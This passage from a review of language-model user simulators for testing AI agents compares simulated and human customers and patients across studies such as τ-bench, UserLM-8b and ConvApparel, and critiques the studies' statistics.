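| GPT-4.1 mini | 72.0% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.4% | 59.9% |

The agent did almost equally well with the top three simulators, but one of them followed its instructions far less often than the others. A developer who looked only at success rates would have no reason to reject it. Success did fall by about 51 percentage points on average when a simulator abandoned its goal or accepted an outcome it should have refused, but this happened only 134 times in about 2,600 conversations.

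The choice of simulator mattered less in a medical setting. In *Do LLMs Triage Like Clinicians?*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested language models on questioning a patient and choosing the right hospital department. Another language model played the patient from an anonymized medical record. The tested models showed largely the same pattern of results when DeepSeek-Chat replaced GPT-4o as the patient.

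This does not contradict Seshadri and colleagues, who measured how high one agent scored rather than a pattern across several models. The patient's role was also probably easier to play as written, because the patient only had to answer questions from a record, while a customer in τ-bench has to pursue several requests, accept or refuse offers, and decide when to stop.

*AppWorld-UL*, a benchmark in which agents can ask a simulated user for help, also describes its results as stable. Its agent scored 39.2 with GPT-4.1 as the user and 44.5 with GPT-5. That difference could matter to someone choosing between two agents that are five points apart, particularly if their published scores came from different simulators.

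### What a script can vouch for

In Kane's terms, these audits mostly concern scoring and generalization. They can show that candidates were given the intended case, that different performers made it about equally hard, and that the checklist or database recorded the right result. Extrapolation also requires the script to resemble real people, which cannot be tested by comparing a performance with the script.

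Following the script more closely can make a simulator less realistic. Jain and Sandhu mark down simulators that volunteer details instead of waiting for the agent to ask, as instructed. Some real customers put everything in their first message, so a simulator that always waited would get full marks on this point but represent those customers badly. Jain and Sandhu call their measure one of "contract fidelity, not human realism", and warn that a high-scoring simulator may still under-represent some dialects or people with accessibility needs.

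Tamblyn's scripts were more grounded in reality because each came from an actual patient. But teachers chose the patients, and Tamblyn thought they tended to avoid cases with many physical findings, which the person playing the patient would have to simulate or actually have. Only 8 of the 250 features were physical findings. An examination in which every portrayal was accurate could therefore still provide little evidence of how well students perform physical examinations.

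The reviewers for *AppWorld-UL* came closest to judging realism, because they asked whether a human with the same information would have replied similarly. Their answers are still opinions, and a reply can seem natural to a reviewer even if few real users would type it.

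## Comparisons of how simulated and real people talk

Zhou and colleagues compared the messages of their 451 human role-players with those of simulated customers who had the same τ-bench tasks.

### The same tasks for people and simulators

The role-players were adults in the United States who take part in paid online studies, and 89% had English as their primary language. Each read a task in a side panel, chatted with the agent as the customer, and typed a stop command when finished. Three separate groups each covered all 165 airline and retail tasks, producing 495 conversations. Zhou and colleagues then had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent was always OpenAI's GPT-5.2, so any systematic difference between the conversations had to come from the customer.

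The researchers used another model, GPT-5, to discard conversations in which the role-player had not followed the task or had answered the closing survey carelessly. One of them checked 51 of GPT-5's decisions and found that it had wrongly rejected 6 of 40 good conversations. If the rejected people were more erratic than the rest, the filter made the human group look less erratic than it was, and therefore closer to the simulators.

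The comparison uses only the customer's messages and mostly counts words and patterns in them. It has four dimensions:

- Communication style includes the length of messages, politeness, and how often the customer writes only "ok" or "sure".
- Information pattern is how much the customer gives away and how early, for example the number of order numbers and email addresses per message.
- Clarification includes questions and expressions of doubt or certainty.
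- Error reaction includes emotional words, accusations and changes of plan.

For each measure, an overlap score called the Sørensen–Dice coefficient compares the simulator's average M with the human average H:

score = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H).

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and the role-players in 15.3% of theirs, so its politeness score is 100 × 2 × 15.3 / 64.3, or about 48. Its score for short messages is only about 7, because 1.0% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of the role-players' messages. The score for each dimension is the average of the scores for its measures.

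The User-Sim Index is the average of six numbers. Four are the dimension scores, and the other two measure how closely the agent's success rates and the simulator's ratings of the agent match those from people. Zhou and colleagues also compared the groups of role-players with each other to see how high a score to reasonably expect. People scored 92.7, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

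| Who played the customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Error reaction | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other role-players | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.6 | 88.9 | 68.2 | 76.9 | 74.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 73.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39.4 | 74.4 | 83.1 | 68.7 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 71.2 |
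| Qwen3-235B | 60.8 | 75.3 | 71.5 | 56.3 | 71.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.1 | 67.1 | 48.9 | 45.3 | 61.7 |

The table includes the best simulator on each dimension. On information, clarification and error reaction, the best one came within about 9 points of the human score. On style the best was 27 points behind, so no simulator was close to people on every dimension.

Zhou and colleagues print some conversations with human and simulated customers side by side. In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name and ZIP code. The person playing the customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o gave the same facts in full sentences and apologized for not remembering the order number. It finished in three turns, while the person took eight. In an airline task, the agent opened the wrong booking. The person wrote "Wrong reservation" twice without explaining.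 GPT-4o apologized and told the agent to add three bags to the booking, even though the agent had just said it was for a different trip. Zhou and colleagues chose these conversations to illustrate their findings, so the examples don't show how common such exchanges are.

An agent that talks only to simulated customers like GPT-4o has few chances to misread a fragmentary message or annoy anyone. The agent did succeed more often with most of the general-purpose simulators than with the role-players. But the simulators differed from people in different directions. GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its messages, twice the human rate, while UserLM-8b did so in 3.0% and used words of certainty about ten times as often as people.

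Word counts measure some of these differences only crudely. The error-reaction measures cover the whole conversation, so a customer who writes "instead" counts as changing plans even if the agent has made no mistake. The human data are also imperfect because the role-players have nothing at stake. The score of 92.7 measures how well role-players agree with each other, and nobody knows how well they would agree with real customers.

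### Why assistants make poor customers

Most user simulators are ordinary chat assistants told to play a customer. Their developers trained them to give complete, orderly and polite answers. A customer typing on a phone has no reason to write that way, and often leaves things out because typing takes effort.

The roles also differ in that a user has to hold on to a goal, while an assistant has to adapt to someone else's (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025). *Flipping the Dialogue* tested simulated users on this with 2,000 conversations in which the user asks a multiple-choice question and the assistant says it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. A person who needed the answer could not supply it. GPT-4o stayed in the user's role in only 39% of these conversations and tried to answer its own question in the rest. In another 2,000 conversations, the assistant suggested a different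 topic, and GPT-4o kept to its original question 71% of the time.

Chat assistants that simulate users are also bad at ending conversations at the right point. Naous and colleagues checked whether simulators ended conversations where the real users had. GPT-4o scored 1.4 out of 100 on their measure, which falls with both missed and premature endings.

More capable assistants are not reliably better at talking like people. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 13 points lower on the index than the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash. Among OpenAI's models, however, the more capable ones tended to resemble people more. *SimBench* (2025) tested 45 language models on a different task, predicting how groups of people respond in surveys and experiments, and found that larger models did better. But the usual training that turns a model into a helpful assistant somewhat reduced its ability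 to reproduce the diversity of people's opinions. These findings are compatible, because a model may correctly predict that many customers write three-word messages and still not write them when asked to play a customer.

### Training on real users' messages

If assistant training is the problem, one remedy is to train a model on the user's half of conversations. Naous and colleagues did this with 343,951 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and ChatGPT. For each conversation, GPT-4o wrote a brief summary of what the user wanted, without the details. The model learned to predict each of the user's messages, and when the user would stop, from this summary and the conversation so far. The researchers started from a version of Meta's Llama 3 that had learned only to continue text, because versions with assistant training gave worse results.

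They evaluated the resulting model, UserLM-8b, partly by its perplexity, which measures how badly real text surprises a model. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words) it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(token | everything before it)).

On 8,011 conversations from a collection not used in training, UserLM-8b had a perplexity of 7.4 on the users' messages, against 36.3 for the assistant version of the same Llama model. A perplexity of 7 means that predicting the next token is, on average, as hard as choosing among seven equally likely ones. UserLM-8b also stayed in the user's role in 94% of the multiple-choice tests. A commercial detector of AI-written text gave the model's opening messages an average 80% likelihood of being human, compared with 90% for real users' messages and 3% for GPT-4o's.

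Naous and colleagues then had UserLM-8b play a user asking GPT-4o for help with 65 mathematics and programming problems. GPT-4o scored 57.4%, compared with 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user. Naous and colleagues consider the lower score more realistic, but their experiment doesn't show that it is. UserLM-8b often added requirements that weren't in the problem, such as a ban on certain built-in functions, and it left out somewhat more of the required information. Both behaviors would lower the assistant's score whether or not real users do the same. To find out which score is more realistic, researchers would have to have real people ask GPT-4o for help with the same 65 problems.

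On τ-bench, where people played the same tasks, UserLM-8b scored 62.0 on Zhou and colleagues' index, well below GPT-4o. Its style score was 30.8, about the same as GPT-4o's. Its messages contained an average of 4.8 identifiers, such as order numbers, compared with 2.6 in people's messages, and it sometimes opened a conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent. Zhou and colleagues suspect that small specialized models can't follow roles as complicated as τ-bench's. Distribution shift probably contributes too, because UserLM-8b learned from people using ChatGPT, with brief summaries as its instructions, while a τ-bench customer has a detailed list of orders, conditions and fallbacks.

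This kind of shift is hard to avoid because developers often use a simulator to test a new agent, while the simulator's training conversations come from older agents. *ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026) describes a test designed at Google for this problem. Paid participants shopped for clothes with an AI recommender, without knowing that they had been randomly assigned one of two versions. The good agent was helpful and had a working search. The bad agent subtly misread keywords, drifted off the subject and had a deliberately degraded search. Participants later reviewed their conversations and reported their satisfaction, frustration and likelihood of buying at each turn. The dataset contains over 4,000 conversations.

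The researchers built three simulators from Google's Gemini models. One had only a written instruction, one also saw similar human conversations as examples at each turn, and one was further trained on the human conversations. Each simulator had 300 conversations with each of the two agents. In the key test, the two simulators that used human data got it only from conversations with the good agent, then talked to the bad one. A simulator that had merely memorized how satisfied shoppers talk would still sound satisfied with the bad agent.

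The simulator with only an instruction did roughly that, and stayed polite and patient. The other two became noticeably more frustrated and rejected more recommendations, as the human shoppers had. This is the most encouraging result in this literature because it concerns how a simulator reacts to a change in the agent, which developers need to know when comparing agents. But it covers only one kind of bad agent. The participants also knew they were using an experimental prototype that might work poorly, which may have made them more forgiving than customers would be.

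The same simulators did less well on the other checks. The ones that used human data came close to people on averages such as message length and the share of recommendations accepted, but statistical tests still found differences. A program trained to tell human from simulated conversations recognized nearly all the simulated ones, even those from the best simulator, because of their flawless grammar and overly regular turn-taking.

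### Giving the simulator a personality

Rewriting the instruction takes much less work than training a new model. Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini on 50 of their tasks. In a persona prompt based on their comparison with people, they told the simulator to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask for clarification, push back and show frustration after errors.

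| | Role-players | Standard prompt | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11.0% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
| Share of words in the first two messages | 32.0% | 43.0% | 38.0% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6.0% | 7.0% | 13.0% |
| Messages containing a dash | 1.7% | 59.0% | 73.0% |
| Messages with emotional words | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages that change the plan | 12.0% | 8.0% | 6.0% |
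| User-Sim Index | | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The simulator's politeness and pacing of information moved closer to the human figures. Its expressions of uncertainty went past the human figure, and it used emotional words less often, even though it had been prompted to show frustration. The index fell by 6.3 points, nearly all because the error-reaction score dropped and the agent's success rates with the simulator matched its success rates with people less closely.

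The drop in the index somewhat exaggerates how much less human the conversations became. The overlap score depends on ratios, so a fall in emotional words from 1.3% to 0.7% of messages lowers the score on that measure by 30 points, while bringing politeness 16 percentage points closer to people raises the score by only about 16. This does not explain the worse match in success rates. Zhou and colleagues call the experiment small and do not conclude that prompting cannot work.

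Such prompts may disappoint partly because changing one trait in a language model can also change others. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) measured how a persona affected 94 items unrelated to the trait it was meant to change. With GPT-5.5, the average unwanted shift was three to six times the tolerance the researchers used as an example, depending on the persona's wording.

Models can also exaggerate a trait into a caricature. Many τ-bench tasks include instructions about the customer's mood, and *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) examined how six simulators responded to them. When told that the customer was extremely distraught, Llama 3-70b wrote stage directions about sobbing and choking back tears, while GPT-4o wrote only "I'm really upset right now." GPT-5-mini's messages averaged 1,218 characters with the mood instructions and 514 without them. Developers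 who use the same tasks with different simulators are therefore testing their agents on quite different customers.

Zhu and colleagues propose copying the habits of particular people instead. They extracted 7,275 profiles from WildChat, each with up to 15 instructions, such as leaving out final punctuation, and usually with quotations to show how far to take each habit. They then had GPT-4o re-create 600 real conversations with and without the user's profile. GPT-4o also judged whether the simulated and real users matched on five aspects of their behavior. The match rate was 24.2% without the profiles and 45.3% with them.

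Technical knowledge, one of the five aspects, matched in 93% of cases with or without a profile. On the other four, profiles raised the average rate from about 7% to 33%. Writing style was the hardest to copy, at 26.2%. The true gain may be smaller, because in 530 of the 600 cases the profile drew at least partly on the conversation that the simulator was supposed to reproduce. Zhu and colleagues removed quotations from that conversation but kept the commands. GPT-4o wrote the profiles, played the user and judged the result, so anything it misses about human writing would affect all three steps.

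Zhu and colleagues also gave randomly chosen profiles to the customers in τ-bench, with GPT-4.1 as the agent. The agent's success rate was on average 3.2 points lower on airline tasks and 3.5 points lower on retail tasks than with customers who had no persona. But the effect ranged from a loss of 15.5 points to a gain of 7.3 across the simulators, and with only six simulators, neither average is clearly different from zero. Zhu and colleagues describe the lower rates as realistic friction, but they had no human role-players for comparison, so the experiment can't show whether those rates are closer to what the agent would achieve with real people.

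Their examples of failed conversations are more informative. A simulated customer with a terse persona wanted to cancel two reservations and told the agent to cancel "the reservations as listed", and the agent cancelled four. Another, whose persona wrote in capitals, typed "GIMME A REFUND PLS" when the task called for compensation, and the agent took it as a request to cancel. Real customers might well cause both mistakes. In a third case, the task required the customer to insist on a refund five times and never agree to cancel, but a customer with a hesitant persona agreed at the first attempt. The persona made the customer depart from the script, so the agent failed a task it was never properly given.

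*CUEing User Simulators* takes a related approach, converting conversations into a learned numerical representation of the user and then turning that into written commands. Because the representation is continuous, the method can generate new users rather than only reuse those in the collection.

### Whether sounding human makes a simulator a valid test

Howard Barrows wanted simulated patients whom a skilled clinician could not detect, and some AI researchers apply a similar standard. *UXSim* (2026), which simulates people using a search engine, states that the best test of a simulator is "whether a human expert finds its behavior believable". Ten graduate students compared its simulator with an older, rule-based one and judged the newer one more realistic 92% of the time. They did not compare either with a real person's searches, and they could read the newer simulator's recorded "thoughts".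 The result shows that it was more believable than a rigid program, which is a weak test of realism. In *VISTA* (2026), two graduate students rated the human-likeness of simulated messages on a three-point scale.

In *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence*, Matos, Buege and colleagues (2026) analyzed 2,053 real conversations between patients and a health chatbot, and found that patients varied widely in how they communicated and expressed emotion. They then built a simulator that controls the patient's clinical facts, emotional state, conversational strategy and communication style separately. In a stricter test, fifteen people tried to tell its conversations from real ones and were right 55% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time if real and simulated conversations were equally common.

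Google's detector, by contrast, recognized nearly every simulated shopper. Different simulators and settings can explain why the results differ, but the kind of judge probably matters too. A program trained on thousands of conversations can learn that simulated users almost never make typing errors, while a person reading one error-free conversation has no reason to be suspicious, since plenty of real people write carefully.

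Language models' ratings differ even more sharply from detectors' ratings. The detector that Naous and colleagues used rated UserLM-8b's messages as far more human than GPT-4o's. In *Intent Speaks Louder* (2026), a language model that wasn't shown the real user's messages scored GPT-4o 89.67 and UserLM 50.05 for authenticity as users. The judge may have rewarded fluency instead of authenticity, or it may have scored UserLM lower because its messages often didn't fit the conversation, a fault it also marked down separately. Either way, a developer could choose a different simulator depending on whether they trusted the detector or the language model. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) gives its judge the real user's messages for comparison and instructs it to penalize known faults, such as asking "How can I help?" or polishing the language of a terse user.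 This should reduce the problem for the listed faults.

Even a perfect judge of single conversations would miss differences between the simulated and real patient populations. Suppose a simulator always plays a calm, articulate patient. Each conversation could pass as real, because some patients are calm and articulate, but 1,000 such conversations would never test an agent on a frightened or confused patient. In *PatientSim*, Kyung, Chung and colleagues (2025) built a patient simulator with varied personas because earlier simulators often lacked the range of patients that doctors see.

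Comparing averages can also miss differences that matter. Suppose half of a shop's customers write 4 words per message and the other half write 36. A simulator that always writes 20 words matches the average and would get an overlap score of 100. But an agent that misunderstands very short messages would fail with half of the real customers and none of the simulated ones. Some newer work therefore compares whole distributions. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) does so for 24 simulators, and *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) compares real and simulated users on several features, including the emotions they express, the personal details they disclose and the errors they make.

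A simulator can also sound unlike a person in ways that do no harm. GPT-5-mini used a dash in 59% of its messages, compared with 1.7% for people. That would quickly give it away, but an agent that looks up orders would probably act the same without the dashes. Validity depends on the differences that change what the agent does. Matos and colleagues looked for such effects by having four language models judge how urgently patients needed care, using five patient personas and 1,164 cases graded by clinicians. The way a patient communicated could significantly change the urgency a model assigned, so in that setting a simulator with the right symptoms but the wrong manner could give a misleading result. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) goes further and judges a simulator by how well an assistant trained with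 it later serves real people, regardless of how human the simulator sounds.

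## Experiments that replace the simulator with people

Simulated customers write differently from people, but this distorts a test only if it changes how often the agent succeeds. To check whether it does, researchers keep the agent and tasks the same, replace the simulator with human role-players, and compare success rates.

### Success rates in customer service

Seshadri and colleagues had people play the customer in 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks. To choose the tasks, they ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then sorted the tasks by the number of successful runs. This gave six difficulty levels, from zero successes to five, and they took three tasks from each. GPT-4o was also the agent that people talked to.

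The role-players lived in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each got four tasks, two from the harder levels and two from the easier ones. The researchers removed customers' names and personality descriptions from the instructions. They told the role-players to pursue every request in the task and invent nothing, but otherwise to behave naturally.

The agent succeeded in 45.2% of the conversations with US participants. Its average with the simulator on these 18 tasks was 50.0%, because the researchers had chosen equal numbers of tasks with simulator success rates of 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. The 4.8-point difference is small, since the simulator average ranged from 46.7% to 55.6% when the researchers reran it with slightly altered instructions.

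Similar averages can hide errors that cancel out, so Seshadri and colleagues also calculated a calibration error:

calibration error = 100 × Σ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the success rate with people at difficulty level i, sᵢ is the rate with the simulator, and wᵢ is the share of the human conversations at that level. The result for US participants was 15.1 points. At the hardest level, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time with people and never with the simulator. At the 60% level, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people, a gap of 21.0 points. If each level had a sixth of the conversations, these two levels contribute (30.8 + 21.0) / 6, or 8.6, of the 15.1 points, and the gaps at the other four levels average just under 10 points.

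Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulators underestimate agents on the hardest tasks and overestimate them on moderately difficult ones. The first conclusion is doubtful because they used the same five runs to sort the tasks by difficulty and to calculate the simulated scores. An agent that succeeds at a task 20% of the time has about a one in three chance of failing it five times in a row (0.8^5). The task then counts as a 0% task, and the agent's success rate will probably be higher in new runs, even with the same simulator, because of regression to the mean.

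A rough calculation suggests that regression to the mean may account for a sizable part of the 15.1-point calibration error. Suppose the true success rates of the tasks are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. A task with k successes in five runs then has an expected true rate of (k + 1) / 7, which is 14% for the hardest level and 86% for the easiest. Even a simulator that matched people exactly would have a calibration error of about 9 points, or about 11 after allowing for chance differences among the three tasks at each level. If more of the tasks almost always succeed or almost always fail, regression to the mean contributes less, perhaps 5 points.

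Under the same assumption, regression to the mean explains about 14 of the 31 points at the hardest level. It explains little at the 60% level, where the expected true rate is 57% and people got 39%. But the average true rate of just three tasks could easily be 10 points away from 57%, so the 18-point gap is not strong evidence either.

The same problem affects a follow-up experiment. When the researchers told the simulator to be less polite, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level, which they took as a sign that difficulty depends on how the simulator behaves. If success rates are evenly spread, repeating the five runs without changing anything would also move about 11 tasks on average. Using one set of runs to sort the tasks and another to score them would avoid the problem.

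Zhou and colleagues largely avoided it in their comparison of 31 simulators with role-players. They sorted tasks by the agent's average success across all the simulators, so luck with any one simulator hardly affected the levels. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and did better with most general-purpose simulators, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time. The human figure comes from 495 conversations and has a standard error of about 2 points, so chance cannot explain the 14-point gap. Picking the highest of 31 simulators does exaggerate the gap somewhat.

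| | Seshadri and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 18 retail, balanced by difficulty | 165 retail and airline |
| Agent | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
| Success with people in the US | 45.2% | 63.6% |
| Success with simulators | 50.0% (GPT-4o) | Up to 77.8% |
| Calibration error of GPT-4o as the customer | 15.1 | 9.6 |
| Calibration error between groups of people | Not reported | 8.1 |

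Both studies found that agents tend to do better with a simulator than with people. The agents' success rates with people are not comparable between the two studies, because Seshadri and colleagues used an older agent and deliberately included many hard tasks. Zhou and colleagues also discarded conversations in which the role-player strayed from the task, and the agent had probably failed many of those.

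The last two rows are more favorable to simulators than the headline figures. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4o's calibration error was only 1.5 points higher than the error between groups of people, a difference smaller than the uncertainty. Yet GPT-4o wrote much less like a person than Qwen3-235B, whose calibration error was 11.7. At least in these tasks, a simulator did not need to write like a person to predict how often the agent would succeed.

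A low success rate for the agent does not show that a simulator is realistic either. Agents succeeded less often with all four models specially trained to imitate users or human conversation than with people, probably because those models struggle with complicated roles. In *CUEing User Simulators*, the agent tested on τ²-bench succeeded 61% of the time with people as customers and 40% with a small Llama model. Giving that model profiles of real users' habits, as Zhu and colleagues proposed, lowered the rate further, to 26% or less.

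Researchers disagree about why agents fail more often with people. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with role-players and 45 with simulators, matched for difficulty. They blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulators. *CUEing User Simulators* attributes 21% of the failures with people mainly to the user, and 29% of those with GPT-5.4 Mini as the simulator. These attributions depend heavily on judgment. If a customer forgets to mention a second item and the agent never asks whether there is anything else, a reader could reasonably blame either the customer or the agent.

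In *CUEing User Simulators*, the agent succeeded 70% of the time with GPT-5.4 Mini as the customer. Removing failures caused by the user or the test environment narrowed the gap with the success rate for human customers only from 9 points to 6. A developer may not want to remove these failures, because real customers also forget things and misread questions, and a good agent should cope with some of that.

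Neither Seshadri and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues had people talk to more than one agent. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, and the simulators ranked in largely the same order of similarity to people, but the human conversations still came from the original agent. The two studies therefore provide evidence about how far simulators inflate one agent's success rate, but almost none about whether the agent that does best with simulators would also do best with people.

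### Dialect and country

The US average in the study by Seshadri and colleagues combines two dialect groups. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English, a dialect spoken mainly by Black Americans. In a statistical model that adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, the odds of success were about 1.8 times as high for the first group.

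The simulator's average success rate of 50.0% was almost right for speakers of Standard American English but nearly 11 points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The calibration error was 11.7 for the first group and 20.3 for the second. The gap in success between the two groups was widest among participants aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, but only 22 participants of that age spoke African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 18 to 34, success was 46.2% in India, 43.5% in Kenya and 43.7% in Nigeria, and these differences were not statistically significant.

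The study cannot show that dialect itself caused the gap. The researchers recruited White participants who said they mostly used Standard American English and Black participants who said they mostly used African American Vernacular English, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The two groups' messages were similar in length and politeness. The agent took the right kind of action with the wrong details, such as exchanging an item for the wrong version, in 39.0% of conversations with Black participants and 25.2% of those with White participants. Misunderstood wording could explain that difference. A more direct test would be to rewrite each message in the other dialect and see whether the agent's actions change.

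Giving the simulator a typical name and a home city did not reliably reduce its calibration error. When Seshadri and colleagues tried this, the error fell by 7.9 points for India but rose by 8.6 points for Kenya. They also sorted the tasks again after each new set of runs, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

### Members of the public asking for medical advice

In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues randomly assigned 1,298 people in the United Kingdom to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source they liked. Participants read short medical scenarios written by doctors. They had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, with options ranging from self-care to calling an ambulance.

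When the three models received the scenarios directly, they identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models identified relevant conditions in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. On both measures they did no better than the control group. Some participants left out important symptoms, and some did not adopt a correct suggestion from the chatbot.

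Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with a language model, using the same scenarios and chatbots. The simulated participants identified relevant conditions about 61% of the time. The simulation captured some of the loss between a chatbot's knowledge and its user's decision, but a developer relying on it would still have expected nearly twice people's actual success rate.

This gap is larger than the one in customer service, probably because the user has more to do. In τ-bench, the agent makes the final change to the database, whereas the participant in the medical experiment has to understand the advice, judge which of several suggestions fits, and write the answer. A language model playing the participant also has extensive medical knowledge, so it can identify which symptoms to mention and which suggestion is plausible, even if it is instructed to play someone with no medical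 training.

However, the participants were not ill. Someone with a real headache can answer questions about it that a written scenario does not cover, and has more reason to read the advice carefully. But fear or pain might make the conversation harder. The experiment shows that simulated users were a poor substitute for people given the same scenarios, but it does not show how well real patients would do.

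*SIM-UT* (2026) is a method for testing medical triage chatbots before launch, using simulated users based on real conversations from services in Kenya, South Africa and India. The paper reports that real conversations are still longer and more varied than simulated ones, and recommends continuing to monitor chatbots after launch.

### Students with real and simulated patients

Medical educators made a similar comparison decades earlier, using real patients. Sanson-Fisher and Poole (1980) tested whether medical students show as much empathy to a simulated patient as to a real one. Forty second-year students each conducted two interviews. Ten saw real patients both times, ten saw simulated patients both times, ten saw a real patient first and a simulated one second, and ten did the reverse. Trained raters listened to recordings of the interviews and scored each student's empathy on a nine-point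 scale.

The scores did not differ significantly between genuine and simulated patients, and the students could not tell which was which. Varying the order made sense, because students might improve or tire by the second interview. But only 20 students saw each kind of patient at the first interview. Groups of that size give an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.9 standard deviations, so Sanson-Fisher and Poole could have missed a moderate difference.

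Similar averages also do not show that a student who is unusually empathetic with a simulated patient is unusually empathetic with a real one. The 20 students who saw both kinds of patient could provide some evidence on this, but with so few students and one interview of each kind, any correlation would be imprecise. The result also covers only empathy in a short interview, so it would not justify the same conclusion about other skills such as diagnosis.

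A more recent study, *Impact of simulated patient-based communication training vs. real patient-based communication training*, separates the effect of simulation from the effect of knowing that the patient is simulated. It divided 146 third-year students into groups that trained with a simulated patient they knew was simulated, a simulated patient they believed was real, or a real patient. Students' self-rated empathy did not differ significantly between the groups. Self-ratings are weaker evidence than the independent ratings in the 1980 study, because a student who listens badly may not notice.

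### From role-players to real customers

Sanson-Fisher and Poole compared actors with genuine patients, but nearly all the experiments with AI agents compare a simulator with role-players, who have a script and nothing at stake. A simulator that matches role-players perfectly may still not match real customers, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge.

The role-players' instructions made them easier to serve than real customers in some ways. Seshadri and colleagues gave participants an opening line with the email address the agent needed, and a list of everything to ask for. Real customers may not know which email address they used, or may describe the wrong problem. But role-players can also be harder to serve, because they have only read about an imaginary order and can easily confuse two items. A real customer holding a broken lamp knows what is wrong with it. Overall, the agent could succeed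 more or less often with role-players than with real customers.

Chen (2026) points out in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* that a real customer can also lose interest, whereas a role-player whose task is to book a flight has to want the flight. Chen examined this in 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. The customers were parents looking for partners for their adult children, and 793 of them eventually paid.

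At several points in each sampled conversation, Chen gave a language model the parent's profile and the real exchange so far, and asked it to write the parent's next message. Chen then used a language model to rate both the real and the simulated message on a scale from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy). The difference between the two ratings is the simulator's bias at that point.

On average, simulated messages overstated interest by 0.40 steps for parents who never paid and by 0.09 steps for parents who did. Among parents who never paid, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. In one example, the real parent wrote "Busy" and the simulated parent asked about the price. After a sales pitch, 45.3% of real parents and 75.2% of simulated ones seemed to be considering a purchase. A developer who relied on the simulator would overestimate how well sales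 pitches work.

Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested, impatient or dismissive. This reduced the average bias across all parents from 0.24 to −0.04. The simulator was now 0.10 steps too interested for parents who never paid and 0.19 steps too reluctant for parents who did. Chen takes the remaining difference between the groups as evidence that the simulator still could not distinguish which parents should lose interest.

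That conclusion does not follow, because a perfect simulator would show a similar difference. Suppose two parents have had identical conversations, but one has privately decided to pay and the other has lost interest, so their next messages rate 4 and 0. The best a simulator can do from the conversation alone is produce each message half the time, for an average rating of 2. It will look too interested compared with the parent who leaves and too reluctant compared with the one who pays. The customer knows what they intend to do and the simulator does not, though Chen argues that the simulator lacks no information because it sees the same conversation.

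The bias across all parents and the replies to sales pitches do not depend on this argument. They are good evidence that a simulator with ordinary instructions shows interest too easily, at least in this service and according to an AI judge. A judge from another model family found the same pattern. But Chen compared single messages within real conversations, so the study does not measure how often an agent succeeds over a whole conversation with either kind of customer.

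Two other studies come close to making the missing comparison. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) had 40 people complete two shopping tasks with Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, and then had a simulated "digital twin" of each person repeat them. The twins' decisions to buy or not matched the people's with an F1 score of 0.9, where 1 is perfect. However, a simulator that always bought would also score 0.9 if people bought something in 82% of sessions. Only about 2% of the pairs chose the same product. The study used a real assistant, but the researchers chose the shopping tasks.

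*SimGym* (2026) tests whether simulated shoppers respond to changes in online shops the way real shoppers do. Across 20 shops, it compares whether a change made simulated and real visitors more or less likely to put something in their basket. With 50 simulated shoppers, the direction matched in about 51% of shops, no better than guessing. With 700, it matched in about 73%. This is modest evidence, and it concerns browsing rather than conversation, but user simulators for AI agents still need this kind of comparison with real people.

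### Correcting a simulated score with a small human sample

Developers do not have to choose between a large, cheap simulation and a small, expensive study with people. Zhou and colleagues suggest testing agents broadly with simulators and then having people complete a smaller set of tasks, including easy and hard ones from each domain. If the smaller set is a random sample of the tasks, a developer can also use it to correct the simulated success rate:

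corrected rate = mean simulated score + mean (human score − simulated score)

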